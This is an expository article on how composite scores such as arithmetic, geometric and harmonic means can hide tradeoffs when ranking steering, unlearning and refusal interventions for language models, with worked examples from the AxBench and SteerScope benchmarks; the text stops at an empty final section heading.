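# Do single composite scores hide the tradeoffs in steering, unlearning and refusal interventions?

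## What these interventions trade, and how several scores become one

A behaviour intervention is a change that developers make to a trained language model, its internal activations or its input to alter one behaviour. They may want a chatbot to sound more cheerful, to lose information about a private person, or to stop helping with malware. Such a change often affects other behaviours too. The cheerful chatbot may get worse at arithmetic, and the one that refuses to write malware may also refuse ordinary programming questions. Researchers therefore measure both the target effect, which is how far the intervention achieves its purpose, and the side effects, which are unintended changes elsewhere. Many benchmarks then combine these measurements into one number, a composite score, and rank methods by it. Every formula for combining them includes a judgement about how much damage a given gain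 is worth, so a different formula can rank a different method first.

### Steering, unlearning and refusal

Steering shifts a model's output toward a concept or style, usually by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. To make a model cheerful, a developer can record its activations on joyful text and on other text, then subtract the average for the other text from the average for the joyful text. The result is a steering vector, v. The developer then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the steering strength.

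Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built their vectors this way, using 500 generated responses that showed the concept and 500 for contrast. To measure the target effect, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had a second model judge whether the concept appeared. To measure the side effect, they tested how much worse steering made the model at predicting a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text.

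Interventions can cause other damage besides worse prediction. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the coherence of the model's text dropped to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) mapped how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were often lopsided. For example, steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B, while steering towards B weakened A. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of these side effects, so it predicts them poorly.

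Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Someone who finds that a chatbot can recite their home address might ask the company to remove it this way. Training a new model from the start without the address is the clean remedy, but it is expensive, so the retrained model serves as the reference for judging cheaper methods. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) measures forgetting by how closely the unlearned model resembles this reference on questions about the deleted material. It scores remaining capability and privacy leakage separately, citing earlier work that found no single unlearning metric both faithful and robust.

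*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tried to make the model Llama-3.1-8B forget the answers to 200 questions about ten authors while keeping the answers to 3,800 others. The original model scored about 50 out of 100 on both sets. An unlearning method called GD lowered the score by 6.3 points on the questions to be forgotten and by 1.5 on the rest. Another method, NPO, lowered the first score more, by 22.9 points, but also took 15.8 points off the second.

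A refusal intervention makes a model decline harmful requests more reliably, or decline harmless ones less often. For example, a company might want its assistant to refuse a request for ransomware but still tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process. The target effect is then that the model answers a smaller share of harmful requests, and the side effect to watch first is false refusal, the declining of harmless requests. If the company instead wants to make an over-cautious model refuse less, the target effect is fewer false refusals, and the side effect to watch first is that the model answers more harmful requests. Interventions aimed at other behaviors can also change refusal. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include both the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and the false refusal rate among the side effects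 they check in steering methods.

### Why a method is a curve

Increasing the steering strength α changes both the presence of the concept and the loss in prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the shape of each curve for a simplified model, then looked for those shapes in eleven real models. The presence of the concept mostly rises along an S-shaped curve. The loss in prediction grows with the square of α near zero and levels off at very high strengths, where the steering vector outweighs everything else in the activations and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

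When target effect is plotted against side effects, each steering method traces a curve, with one point for each strength. Scores such as 80 on target effect and 48 on quality therefore describe a method only at the chosen strength. Unlearning and refusal training also have adjustable settings, such as the number of training steps or the weight on the forgetting objective.

Yang and colleagues found that weak interventions improved some scores they were not aimed at. This is compatible with the conclusion of Taimeskhanov and colleagues that steering always hurts overall prediction. Their theorem concerns a model that has already learned its data perfectly, so any steering makes its predictions worse, but a benchmark score can still rise or fall.

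### Three means and their exchange rates

Let T be the target effect and Q be general quality, both scored from 0 to 100, with higher values better. Let w be the weight on T, between 0 and 1. Three formulas for the composite score S are common.

| Mean | Formula for S | Points of T that make up for losing one point of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic | wT + (1 − w)Q | (1 − w)/w |
| Weighted geometric | T^w × Q^(1 − w) | (1 − w)/w × (T/Q) |
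| Weighted harmonic | 1 ÷ [w/T + (1 − w)/Q] | (1 − w)/w × (T/Q)² |

The last column gives the exchange rate, which is how much T must rise per unit of a small fall in Q to keep S fixed. It equals the partial derivative of S with respect to Q divided by the partial derivative of S with respect to T. These derivatives are 1 − w and w for the arithmetic mean, (1 − w)S/Q and wS/T for the geometric mean, and (1 − w)S²/Q² and wS²/T² for the harmonic mean. S cancels from the ratio for the geometric and harmonic means. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, and Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into AI benchmarking with *Dynaboard*, a leaderboard platform for language models.

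With equal weights, the arithmetic mean always lets one point of target effect offset one lost point of quality. Under the geometric and harmonic means, the lower the quality, the more target effect is needed to offset a further loss. At T = 90 and Q = 40, the rate is 2.25 points of target effect per point of quality under the geometric mean and about 5 under the harmonic. At T = 90 and Q = 10, the rates are 9 and 81.

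These are slopes, and the means differ even more over a full one-point step. Suppose a method at T = 90 and Q = 10 loses one point of quality. Under the arithmetic mean, raising T to 91 restores its score. Under the geometric mean, T must rise to 100. Under the harmonic mean, no increase in T is enough, because an equally weighted harmonic mean of two positive numbers is always less than twice the smaller one. With Q at 9, the score therefore stays below 18, which was the old score.

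In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the study of how to choose between options judged on several criteria, compensation means that good performance on one criterion offsets poor performance on another. All three means are compensatory, to different degrees. The arithmetic mean gives 50 both to an untouched model with T = 0 and Q = 100 and to a wrecked one with T = 100 and Q = 0. The harmonic mean gives both zero, under the usual convention for zeros, which is a good reason to prefer it. It is also popular. AxBench, a steering benchmark, takes the harmonic mean of three scores, and *Cascade* (2026), on unlearning, takes the harmonic mean of a forgetting index and a utility score.

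*Learning What to Forget* (2026) instead ranks unlearning methods by subtracting the fraction of the retain-set score lost from the fraction of the forget-set score removed, so it weights the two equally. The same subtraction on the Llama-3.1-8B figures, in points, puts NPO ahead of GD by 7.1 to 4.8. Yet *Can Agents Truly Forget?* describes GD's result as the favourable balance, and GD does have the better ratio, removing 4.2 points of unwanted knowledge for each point of collateral loss, compared with about 1.4 for NPO. NPO removes 16.6 more points of unwanted knowledge than GD but does 14.3 more points of damage. GD is therefore the better choice if a point of retained knowledge is worth more than 1.16 points of forgetting, and NPO is better if it is worth less.

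Exchange rates also depend on normalisation, the rescaling of measurements to a common range before they are combined. Stretching a narrow range to fill the whole scale makes each original point count for more. A weight therefore means little without its range, so swing weighting, a technique from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), sets each weight with reference to its range. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that weights in arithmetic and geometric means express trade-offs rather than simply measuring importance.

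### Rules without an exchange rate

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. Dominance requires no weights, and anyone who wants more of every criterion has to accept it. But it seldom settles a choice. The British government's 2009 manual *Multi-criteria analysis* notes that dominance is usually rare in practice, and that small errors in the data can create or remove it.

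A lexicographic rule ranks by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. This amounts to an infinite exchange rate, so a method with T = 90.1 and Q = 5 beats one with T = 90 and Q = 40. Scores with decimals rarely tie, so the second criterion hardly ever matters. According to the manual, such rules have contributed little to public-sector decisions.

A threshold constraint sets a minimum on one criterion and ranks whatever passes on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, mentions absolute minimums as a way to limit compensation before any scoring begins. For steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend maximising the concept's presence while keeping the loss in prediction within a fixed limit. An intervention whose quality falls below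 the minimum is rejected however strong its target effect, and quality beyond the minimum doesn't affect the ranking. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts thresholds that have an independent justification, such as a safety limit, but warns of bias when people set them already knowing how the options score.

### Three invented methods

Suppose method A scores 90 on target effect and 40 on quality, B scores 80 and 48, and C scores 60 and 62. The means in this table use equal weights.

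| Rule | A (90, 40) | B (80, 48) | C (60, 62) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65.0 | 64.0 | 61.0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 60.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 55.4 | 60.0 | 61.0 | C |
| Arithmetic mean, each criterion first stretched so that the worst method gets 0 and the best 100 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 | B |
| Lexicographic, target effect first | 90 | 80 | 60 | A |
| Lexicographic, quality first | 40 | 48 | 62 | C |
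| Quality at least 45, then target effect | fails | 80 | 60 | B |
| Quality at least 60, then target effect | fails | fails | 60 | C |
| Pareto dominance | on the front | on the front | on the front | none |

Each method ranks first under some defensible formula. The three columns could also be one steering method at high, medium and low strength, in which case the choice of formula determines which version researchers publish.

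Changing the weights in the arithmetic mean (on the original scores) has a similar effect. C wins when the weight on target effect is below about 41%, A wins above 44%, and B wins only between the two. If B had scored 47 on quality, it would still have been on the Pareto front, but no weights would have put it first, because a weighted arithmetic mean can never select a point where the front curves inward.

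### When does the lost information matter?

A composite always discards information. B's arithmetic mean of 64 is also the mean of a method that scores 64 on both criteria, so the two scores can't be recovered from the mean. The loss matters if it would change the decision, which depends on what the decision is (choosing one model, say, or ranking twenty) and on the range of exchange rates that the people making it would accept. The arithmetic mean in the table above is safe to use for someone certain that target effect deserves 60% of the weight, but not for someone who would accept any weight from 35% to 50%, because each of the three methods scores highest at some weight in that range.

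It also depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that the same leaderboard number can describe either success on the tests that were run or usefulness under a stated rule for trading success against cost. A buyer can use only the second to decide what to pick, and only if they accept the rule.

There is still a strong case for single scores. A company that must deploy one model has to choose one point on the Pareto front. If it picks B over A without a formula, it has still judged that gaining 10 points of target effect is worth losing 8 of quality, and a written formula at least lets others dispute that judgement. Tuning needs a single score even more, because a sweep over strengths and settings can produce hundreds of pairs, and a program that searches them needs one quantity to maximise. *Forget What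 Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) introduces an aggregated metric to identify its best unlearning configuration, and Yang and colleagues use a composite to fix one strength per method before their later experiments. A composite is also far better than the target effect alone. *Learning What to Forget* uses one so that a method gets no credit for forgetting by degrading the whole model.

Readers also want a leaderboard they can take in at a glance. Ma and colleagues argue for a default ranking whose weights each user can change. On their leaderboard for sentiment classification, the default gives accuracy half the weight, and the small, fast model FastText comes last of seven. When they shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third. The top two models kept their places, so a user who only wanted the best one would have chosen the same model from either ranking.

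Other rankings also change little when the scoring changes. In *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, Wang and Rangaiah (2025) score four options with a weighted sum and again with a weighted product. Third and fourth place swap, but the winner is the same. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by the plain average of nine metrics, and recomputes the ranking with each metric left out in turn. The lowest agreement with the published order was a Kendall's tau of 0.974, where 1 means an identical order.

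That is about as harmless as a composite gets, probably because a model that does well on one of the nine metrics tends to do well on the rest. There is less reason to trust a composite for interventions. The target effect and the damage generally both increase with steering strength, so methods that do well on one measurement often do poorly on the other.

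## AxBench: a harmonic mean for steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors with simpler ways of changing a model's output, such as prompting. It scores each method by the harmonic mean of three ratings, in order to reward methods that add a concept to the text without ruining the text. Several later steering papers use this score or a variant.

### From a concept to a score

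AxBench has 500 concepts, such as mathematical symbols or references to JSON (a format for storing data). They come from the labels of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues have the steered model respond to ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 steering strengths.

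A second language model then judges each response. It gives a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the response expresses the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score for the response is

S = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose the concept is JSON and the instruction asks how to boil an egg.

| Response | C | I | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
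| An ordinary recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The word "JSON" repeated for a page | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A recipe with a stray remark about JSON | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A JSON file of egg prices | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A recipe written as a JSON file | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For each concept, Wu and colleagues average S over five of the ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths and pick the strength with the highest average. They then report the average S at that strength on the other five instructions. The highest of 14 noisy averages is usually a bit higher than the true average at that strength, and using separate instructions for the reported score removes that bias.

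The judge rates each quality in a separate call and ignores the other two. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) adapted the three judge prompts, and under its instruction prompt the judge rates only whether the text is on topic, not how informative it is. A fluent recipe that recommends boiling an egg for two hours could therefore get full marks for instruction and fluency. AxBench doesn't measure other side effects, such as lost knowledge or weaker refusals.

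### The results

The *AxBench* leaderboard includes both the original methods and later entries. This table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, with steering at layer 20. The last column shows the possible range, calculated from the score, for the share of responses with no zero rating. Each such response scores between 1 and 2, so their share must lie between half the score and the full score (up to 100%).

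| Method | Score (out of 2) | Responses with no zero rating |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer (a second network writes a steering vector from a description of the concept) | 1.091 | 55–100% |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 54–100% |
| RePS (a vector trained on preferences between responses) | 0.892 | 45–89% |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector, introduced with AxBench) | 0.630 | 32–63% |
| SAE, with better selection of features | 0.546 | 27–55% |
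| DiffMean (average activations with the concept minus average activations without it) | 0.322 | 16–32% |
| SAE | 0.191 | 10–19% |

Among the original methods, prompting scored highest by a wide margin. At least four in five responses from the plain SAE method failed completely on one of the three ratings. The score doesn't show whether prompting produced slightly flawed responses nearly every time or perfect ones about half the time, a difference that would matter a lot to users.

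HyperSteer has a small lead over prompting on the leaderboard, with an overall average of 0.917 to 0.894, but it has results for only two of the four combinations of model and layer. On those two, prompting averages 0.903.

Choosing features more carefully improves the poor result for SAEs. Filtering the features raised their score from 0.191 to 0.546 in the table. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), presented as a partial rebuttal of AxBench, found that SAEs with well-chosen and well-labelled features can match LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. These results concern which features to steer with, and the scoring formula has separate problems.

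### Which faults count as equal

A JSON file of egg prices and a recipe with a stray remark about JSON both score 1.5 in the example above, so a half-relevant answer and a weak concept count as equal faults. Clumsy writing counts the same, since ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 in any order. A shop that wants a cheerful assistant would probably prefer a slightly flat answer to the customer's question over a cheerful answer to half of it. A researcher testing whether a vector captures cheerfulness might prefer the opposite.

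Of the 27 possible sets of three ratings, 19 contain a zero and score 0. The other eight score 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A geometric mean would give them 1, 1.26, 1.59 or 2 respectively, so the choice between the two means changes a response's score by less than 0.1. The metric is severe almost entirely because a single zero makes the whole score 0. If no rating is 0, lowering one from 2 to 1 reduces the score by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and lowering one from 1 to 0 reduces it by 1 to 1.5.

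These steps determine how much a gain on one response can offset losses on others. If stronger steering brings the concept into a response that lacked it (from 0, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 2), the total rises by 2 points. That gain offsets the loss from four other responses that each become slightly clumsy and drop half a point, or from one perfect response that turns into gibberish.

### Averaging responses or averaging ratings

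AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings and then averages these scores. Averaging each rating over all responses first, and then taking the harmonic mean, can give a very different result. For example, two responses with ratings of (2, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 2) score 2 and 0, for an average of 1.0. Averaging their ratings first gives (1, 2, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.5.

Averaging the ratings first always gives a score at least as high, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. It can also give a positive score when no response succeeds. Suppose one response expresses the concept but ignores the question (2, 0, 2), while another answers the question but omits the concept (0, 2, 2). The average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response before averaging, which gives 0. That is the right score here because neither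 response did what the user wanted.

The right ranking is less clear when the earlier pair is compared with two responses that are both rated (1, 2, 2). The average ratings are identical, but AxBench gives 1.0 to the method that succeeds half the time and 1.5 to the one that always partly succeeds. A user who can retry until the concept appears may well prefer the lower-scoring method.

The order also limits what readers can check. Wu and colleagues chart each method's average for each rating, but even with the exact averages, readers would need the ratings of individual responses to recompute the overall scores.

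### Choosing the strength fixes the tradeoff

AxBench uses the same composite score to choose each method's steering strength and to rank the methods, so the way the composite trades one component score against another affects both the strength chosen and the ranking.

Suppose method A makes a chatbot more formal. At strength 1, half of its responses are perfect (2, 2, 2) and half are readable but not formal at all (0, 2, 2), so it averages 1.0. At strength 2, 70% are perfect and the other 30% are gibberish full of formal phrases (2, 0, 0), so it averages 1.4. Method B has one usable strength, at which 60% of responses are perfect and 40% are readable but informal, for an average of 1.2.

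AxBench's procedure would select strength 2 for A and rank A above B. A company that can't send gibberish to its customers would have to run A at strength 1, where it scores 1.0, so B is the better method for that company. Publishing A's three ratings at strength 2 would show the company the gibberish problem but not how A performs at strength 1, so the company needs the results at every strength. Wu and colleagues plot concept ratings against instruction ratings, which shows part of this tradeoff, but their headline ranking uses only the selected strengths.

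The choice of strength is also noisy because it is based on only five responses per concept. If one response's score rises from 0 to 1.5, the average for that strength rises by 0.3, almost as much as DiffMean's score in the table above.

### Does the formula keep incoherent text from winning?

Wu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a method couldn't win by forcing the concept into incoherent text. This works for a single response. Gibberish gets 0 for fluency and therefore 0 overall, however often it mentions the concept. An unsteered response that never mentions the concept also gets 0.

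The harmonic mean gives weaker protection when scoring a whole method, because good responses can offset incoherent ones. For example, Scherbakov and colleagues built steering vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and tested them at strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. They flagged a response as repetitive if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, but kept these responses in the evaluation.

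When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the second concept in each pair, the composite kept improving up to a strength of 0.5, the highest they tried, even though 19.1% of the responses were repetitive at that strength. For Qwen3-8B, 47.0% were repetitive at 0.5, but the composite peaked earlier, at 0.25, so maximising it ruled that strength out. Maximising it for Llama would mean accepting repetition in about a fifth of responses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, and the formula can't be adjusted to reflect this.

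AxBench's rationale for its formula justifies giving 0 to an incoherent response, but not treating a weakly expressed concept, a half-relevant answer and a clumsy sentence as equally bad, or letting a success in one response offset a severe failure in another.

### How later papers changed the recipe

Some papers report the best result over all steering strengths for more than one measure. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests HARP, in which an AI agent searches a database of stored activations and builds a steering vector from what it finds. On ten AxBench concepts, HARP reached 0.78 out of 2 on concept relevance but only 0.20 out of 2 on the joint score. SAE features reached 0.42 and 0.02 on the same measures.

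Balasubramanian and Feizi picked the best strength for each concept separately for the two measures, so the concept score of 0.78 may come from stronger steering than the joint score of 0.20. The two scores still show that the steering behind the 0.78 damaged instruction-following or fluency. A response with full marks for both always has a joint score at least as high as its concept score, so without damage the joint score at those strengths would have been at least 0.78. It can't have been above 0.20, the best joint score at any strength. Balasubramanian and Feizi also report that fluency and instruction-following collapsed at high strengths.

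The size of HARP's lead over the SAE features also depends on the measure. HARP beats them by a factor of ten on the joint score but by less than a factor of two on concept relevance. The paper's summary of its contributions gives the tenfold figure. That ratio is fragile because the SAE method had a joint score above zero on only one of the ten concepts.

Other papers leave out one of AxBench's three ratings. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) had models continue neutral opening phrases, so there were no instructions to follow, and it took the harmonic mean of only the concept and fluency ratings. With two ratings instead of three, a low concept rating lowers the score more. A concept rating of 1 and a fluency rating of 2 give 67% of the maximum, compared with 75% in AxBench when concept is rated 1 and the other two are rated 2. The paper chose among 14 steering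 strengths by five-fold cross-validation, testing each fifth of the phrases at the strength picked on the other four fifths.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, kept all three ratings but separated the intended effect from the damage by plotting the concept rating against a harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following at each of 12 strengths. In the plot, DiffMean on a comparable model came close to their own model's concept ratings only at strengths where quality had collapsed, which a single score per method would have hidden. But to test whether hostile prompts could undo the steering, they needed one strength per method, and they chose it by the harmonic mean of concept and fluency. Because that score leaves out instruction-following, they could have chosen a strength at which the model ignored its instructions.

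Scherbakov and colleagues also show the three ratings separately. The concept rating rises with steering strength while the other two fall. They subtract the score of an unsteered response to the same prompt, which is useful because their prompts were about the theme of each concept, so an unsteered model could already express the concept.

Yang and colleagues use AxBench's formula but choose one strength per method for all concepts, which is a harder test than choosing one for each concept. They choose it on the evaluation prompts and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) use a judge and also search directly for the target term where the concept allows it, as with temperatures.

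With so many variants, scores from different papers aren't comparable, even when the formula is the same. SAEs score 0.140 on the AxBench leaderboard for Gemma-2-9B at layer 31. Balasubramanian and Feizi got 0.02 with the same model, layer and formula, but they used ten concepts, seven strengths and a different judge.

### How well the judge agrees with people

All these scores depend on a language model's ratings. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with one human annotator's on the same 50 responses, half of them from AxBench. The intraclass correlation was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the judge matched that annotator fairly well. But with only one annotator, the comparison can't show whether two people would agree with each other any more closely.

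Random disagreements should mostly cancel out over the roughly 2,500 responses behind each score, so they don't cast doubt on the gap between prompting and plain SAEs. A consistent bias wouldn't cancel out, and if the judge rated every response too high by the same amount, a correlation wouldn't show it. Overrating matters most between 0 and 1, where one step can raise a response's score by up to 1.5 points. If the judge gave a 1 for fluency where people would give a 0 on just 1% of one method's responses, that method's score could rise by 0.015, almost as much as HyperSteer's 0.016 lead over prompting in the table.

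## SteerScope: adding eleven side effects to the comparison

A steering method can ruin a model's arithmetic and still rank first on AxBench, because the only side effects included in the score are relevance and fluency. SteerScope, an evaluation suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, covers eleven side effects. It compares 23 methods on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen steer activations, and the other four are two prompting baselines and two fine-tuning baselines.

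For methods with an adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues usually tested 14 settings. They plotted how well the text expressed the concept, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, against the average of the eleven side effects. Each of these methods appears as a curve, and prompting appears as a single point.

### How eleven measurements become one

| Side effect | Measurement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction relevance | How closely the response relates to the instruction | 0–2 |
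| Fluency | How natural the writing is | 0–2 |
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions | 0–1 |
| SuperGLUE | Average score on eight language-understanding tasks | 0–1 |
| MATH | Accuracy on the easiest level of a set of maths problems | 0–1 |
| IFEval | Share of prompts with every checkable instruction followed | 0–1 |
| TruthfulQA | Accuracy in choosing between a true and a false answer | 0–1 |
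| BBQ, ambiguous | Size of social bias when the text leaves the answer open | 0–1 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Size of social bias when the text settles the answer | 0–1 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | Share that get an unsafe answer | 0–1 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | Share that the model refuses | 0–1 |

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues take the change from the unsteered model, count deterioration as positive, and divide by the range. The composite is the average of the eleven results. Suppose steering lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 and MMLU accuracy from 70% to 60%, and changes nothing else. The normalised losses are 0.2 and 0.1, so the composite is 0.3 ÷ 11, or about 0.027.

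The ranges come from the measurement scales, so adding or dropping a method can't change another method's composite. It can when each criterion is rescaled from the worst method to the best. That rescaling put B first among the three invented methods A (90, 40), B (80, 48) and C (60, 62). Adding a method D with a target effect of 70 and a quality of 0 moves A into first place, with 82.3 to B's 72.0, although the measurements for A and B are the same as before.

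Fixed ranges have a different weakness because some measurements can't move far. Random guessing gets half of the TruthfulQA questions right, so a model that starts at 70% and breaks down completely loses only about 0.2, while its fluency can lose almost the full range. Equal weights then give fluency much more influence. A broken model may also give fewer usable answers to harmful requests, which lowers its composite.

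Groups with more measurements also get more weight in the average. Yang and colleagues sort the side effects into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. Language quality has one measurement, fluency, and the other two groups have five each, so fluency gets 9% of the weight. Averaging within each group first would have given it 33%. Because every measurement counts equally, a gain of ten percentage points on easy maths problems cancels out an equal rise in unsafe answers, a trade few companies would accept.

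### The verdict on A-PSR

A-PSR's change in rank is the most instructive. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) designed the method to imitate prompting by changing the model's activations. They compared activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering is equally strong at every token. A-PSR therefore uses a small trained component at each layer to set the steering strength for each token.

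On AxBench, A-PSR scored 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, ahead of prompting at 1.075. Heyman and Vandeputte also published the three average ratings for A-PSR and for their own run of prompting, which scored 1.054. A-PSR did better on the concept (1.202 to 1.055) and worse on relevance (1.743 to 1.858) and fluency (1.096 to 1.132). The arithmetic mean of those ratings is 1.347 for A-PSR and 1.348 for prompting, so the lead vanishes. On Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR led by 0.871 to 0.720 on the AxBench score but trails by 1.178 to 1.184 on the arithmetic mean. AxBench's formula, which gives zero to any response without the concept, produced the clear win. (A-PSR might do better on the arithmetic mean at a strength chosen for it.)

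Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the methods on 50 concepts with English prompts. The table gives changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B, all on scales of 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | AxBench-style score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
| Prompting (another model writes a prompt for each concept) | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
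| Prompting with one fixed sentence | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 | 0.985 |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 | 0.913 |
| DiffMean | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |

A-PSR leads on the AxBench-style score. Compared with prompting, it scores 0.326 points higher on concept and 0.222 points lower on relevance and fluency combined. If relevance and fluency count equally, prompting is the better choice for anyone who values a point of either at more than about 1.5 points of concept. The fixed sentence produces even stronger concept expression than A-PSR, but it instructs the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, so relevance falls.

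Two other details weaken the case for a fixed ranking. HyperSteer narrowly leads prompting on the AxBench leaderboard but trails it by about 0.12 here. Yang and colleagues used different training data and one strength for all concepts, so the order depends on more than the formula. A-PSR's lead also depends on having enough examples. When trained on 24 labelled responses per concept instead of 144, it had an average gain of 0.914 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.062 for prompting.

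Counting all eleven side effects makes A-PSR look more damaging. At the strength with the best AxBench-style score, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 across the full set of concepts, with a composite side effect of 0.12, meaning that the eleven measurements got worse by an average of 12% of their ranges. The relevance and fluency losses in the table would contribute only about 0.014 of that. If losses on the full set are similar, roughly nine tenths of the measured damage comes from side effects that AxBench doesn't measure.

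Yang and colleagues conclude that on both models, whenever an activation method expresses the concept more strongly than prompting, it also has a larger composite side effect. This differs from the AxBench verdict partly because they changed the rule for comparing methods as well as the criteria. At the strengths in the table above, A-PSR already fails to dominate prompting on AxBench's own three ratings, because it scores better on one and worse on two. The added side effects show how much damage accompanies the stronger concept, and the full curves extend the comparison to other strengths.

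Prompting doesn't dominate A-PSR either. Someone who needs a concept expressed more strongly than prompting can achieve may reasonably accept A-PSR's damage, and Yang and colleagues recommend activation steering because it can produce these stronger effects.

The damage also depends on the language of the test prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, most of the stronger steering methods expressed concepts about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but relevance usually suffered more. HyperSteer's loss of relevance rose from 0.442 to 0.820, and A-PSR's from 0.198 to 0.270. Testing only in English would therefore tend to underestimate the side effects in these other languages.

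### A million sets of weights

Yang and colleagues chose equal weights, so they checked whether their conclusion held under other weights. They drew a million random sets of eleven weights, with each set adding up to 1, and recalculated the composite for every method and strength. Prompting was undominated in a draw if no other option had both a higher concept rating and a lower composite side effect. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) describes this kind of random reweighting as standard in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a branch of MCDA. That paper used equal weights to rank models that classify cell samples, then used random weights to check whether its selection depended on that choice.

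The weights came from symmetric Dirichlet distributions, which have one parameter that controls how evenly the weight is spread. When it is 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely. Higher values keep the weights close to equal, and lower ones concentrate them on a few measurements. The last column below is calculated from the distributions.

| Dirichlet parameter | Prompting undominated, Gemma-2-2B | Prompting undominated, Gemma-2-9B | Draws with more than half the weight on one side effect |
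|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (nearly equal) | 100.00% | 100.00% | almost none |
| 1 (uniform) | 99.83% | 99.92% | about 1% |
| 0.2 (concentrated) | 88.61% | 92.07% | about 47% |

Prompting's position doesn't depend on the weights being exactly equal. But very few of the uniform draws represent someone with a single overriding concern. For example, a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers might care more about unsafe answers than about the other ten side effects combined. With eleven weights, the chance that a given one exceeds half is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Even if another method dominated prompting for every company of this kind, the result for uniform draws would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

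The concentrated draws are more informative about such users. Another option dominated prompting in about one in nine of them on the smaller model and one in thirteen on the larger. Knowing which side effects were weighted most heavily in those cases would let a company see whether its own priorities were among them.

Being undominated is also a weak requirement. The option with the highest concept rating is undominated in every draw, however badly it damages the model, because no other option matches that rating. Prompting's 99.9% is therefore not the probability that prompting is best. The test varies the weights among side effects but doesn't set how much damage a stronger concept is worth, and the choice between prompting and A-PSR depends on that.

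Results can be much less stable when the test is which model comes first. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) applied random weights to the six benchmarks averaged by the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the top model changed in 38% of draws. With 4,576 models in the ranking, some of these changes may be swaps between models with similar scores. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) treats a ranking as fragile if small changes in the weights rearrange it substantially, but as fairly reliable if they cause only minor swaps. For a buyer, it hardly matters if a nearly identical model takes first place. Still, the leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on the leaderboard's maths benchmark, so it would have been a bad choice for someone who wanted a model for maths.

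Random weights also don't account for measurement error. The confidence intervals that Yang and colleagues give for these percentages cover only the variation from drawing the weights at random. The concept, relevance and fluency ratings come from GPT-4o-mini. When Wu and colleagues checked its ratings for AxBench, they correlated at 0.58 with those of five people, whose ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another. GPT-4o-mini is thus about as good as another human rater, but human raters don't agree very closely on this task.

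### When the side effects disagree

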